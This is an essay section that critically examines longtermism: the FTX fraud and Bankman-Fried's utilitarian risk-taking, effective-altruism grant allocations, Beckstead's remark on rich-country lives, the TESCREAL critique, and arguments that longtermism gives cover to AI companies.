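### The FTX fraud

The most serious known crime by a prominent supporter of longtermism is the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had chosen, with MacAskill's encouragement, a career in finance to give his earnings away. In 2022 his foundation started a fund for projects to improve the long-term future, which had committed about $132 million by the end of June. FTX collapsed that November, with some $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Much of it had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, which used it for loan repayments, investments, political donations and other spending. A jury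 convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds didn't work. She said the only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever produced the most good.

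Bankman-Fried was also unusually willing to gamble. Most people value their second million less than their first, but he argued that money given to good causes keeps doing good at nearly the same rate, so an altruist should take risks that a selfish person would avoid. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried accepted, with some caveats, and was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.2, but the chance that any Earth is left is only about 1 in 840. Someone who followed maxipok would refuse the first round, while someone who simply multiplied value by probability would accept all ten.

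This evidence links the fraud to a way of thinking that the cosmic-stakes argument also uses, but it does not show that the argument caused the fraud. Ellison was a cooperating witness who hoped for a lighter sentence, and Bankman-Fried denied at trial that he had defrauded anyone. Shortly after the collapse, he told a Vox journalist that his talk about ethics had been mostly, though not entirely, a front. Many financiers have stolen from customers without any such philosophy, and one case cannot show whether longtermists do so more or less often than others.

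The FTX case does count against relying too much on written warnings. Yudkowsky's essay had been available for 14 years when FTX failed, and Ord's warning for more than two, but neither protected FTX's customers.

### Where the money went

Neglect is a more common worry than fraud, and grant records offer some evidence about it. Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* describes a movement that began with global poverty and factory farming and came to direct over $400 million a year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2019 about 44% of that money went to global health and about 10% to reducing risks from AI.

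Open Philanthropy's grants show a similar pattern. According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 it had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million to other work on global catastrophic risks. That $332 million was given over several years, whereas in 2021 alone Open Philanthropy planned to give $300 million to charities that GiveWell recommended, most of which improve health in poor countries. It later reduced that support to about $100 million a year. So at least until 2021, its best-known longtermist work grew alongside a large health programme rather than replacing it.

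These totals don't show what donors would have done if they had never heard of longtermism. If they would have spent the $196 million on bednets, they would have saved some 49,000 lives, at about $4,000 each. That would be a real loss, and nobody can yet say whether the AI work was worth it. The totals also leave out talented people who chose AI safety over medicine or development. But rich countries spend around $200 billion a year on foreign aid, so even if all the AI money had come from aid, the poor would have lost about a thousandth of one year's budget.

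Torres has found a passage in Beckstead's 2013 dissertation that suggests something worse than neglect. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Torres connects this with white supremacy. Saving a life costs far more in rich countries, however. American agencies will pay $7 million or more to save one, and at that price the lasting effects of saving a life would have to be about 1,750 times as large in the United States to make up for the higher cost. Beckstead's remark therefore gives donors no reason to move money from poor countries to rich ones. But it does rank living people by their usefulness to the future, which many will find wrong whatever the practical result.

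### Ancestry and interests

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres published a paper about the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their argument that these movements overlap in membership, share visions of utopia and apocalypse, and descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, adds on a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* that old prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of safety to avoid accountability.

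Parts of this history are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1990s email to the Extropians' list in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people.

An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, also introduced the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which Gebru's fellow researchers use every day. The cosmic-stakes argument also has other sources, since Parfit compared his three outcomes before the Extropians existed. But when a conclusion depends on somebody's judgement, it is reasonable to ask whose. Readers can check Bostrom's arithmetic without trusting him, but his picture of a good posthuman life depends on his judgement. *Whose Safety?*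 (2026) argues that visions of an AI utopia are presented as liberating all of humanity but leave out Black and marginalized people.

People within the bundle also disagree sharply. Bostrom ranked safety above speed, while More had little patience with predictions of doom. Torres replies, in an article that DAIR quotes, that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The two groups still disagree about whether to slow down.

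Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on their historical account. They argue that engineers can test a product built for a defined job, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe would agree.

Other critics attribute the argument's popularity to the interests it serves. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the charge that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that an ideology of technological salvation turns the growth of technology companies into a moral duty and reduces the world's problems to ones that technology can solve. He also thinks the promised future in space is largely fantasy.

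In the April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argued that longtermism presents building AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, and so encourages people to overlook the harm that AI companies do now, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use. She noted that Elon Musk had called *Astronomical Waste* "likely the most important paper ever written", and that AI billionaires fund the institutes where longtermists work.

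Crary traces effective altruism back to Silicon Valley, partly because Yudkowsky wrote of "effective altruism" in 2007. This is weak evidence for a movement's origins, since she links to *Scope Insensitivity*, his essay about the oil-soaked birds, which uses the phrase "effective altruist" only in passing. Her account of the argument's conclusion is also mistaken. If safety matters more than speed, as the argument implies, companies should not race each other to build AI. Crary mentions that Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centres, which would not serve the companies' interests.

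She has a stronger case against how some believers used their money. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried's companies put in another $500 million. These backers hoped careful developers would make AI safer, but they also helped fund the race that the argument gives reason to avoid.
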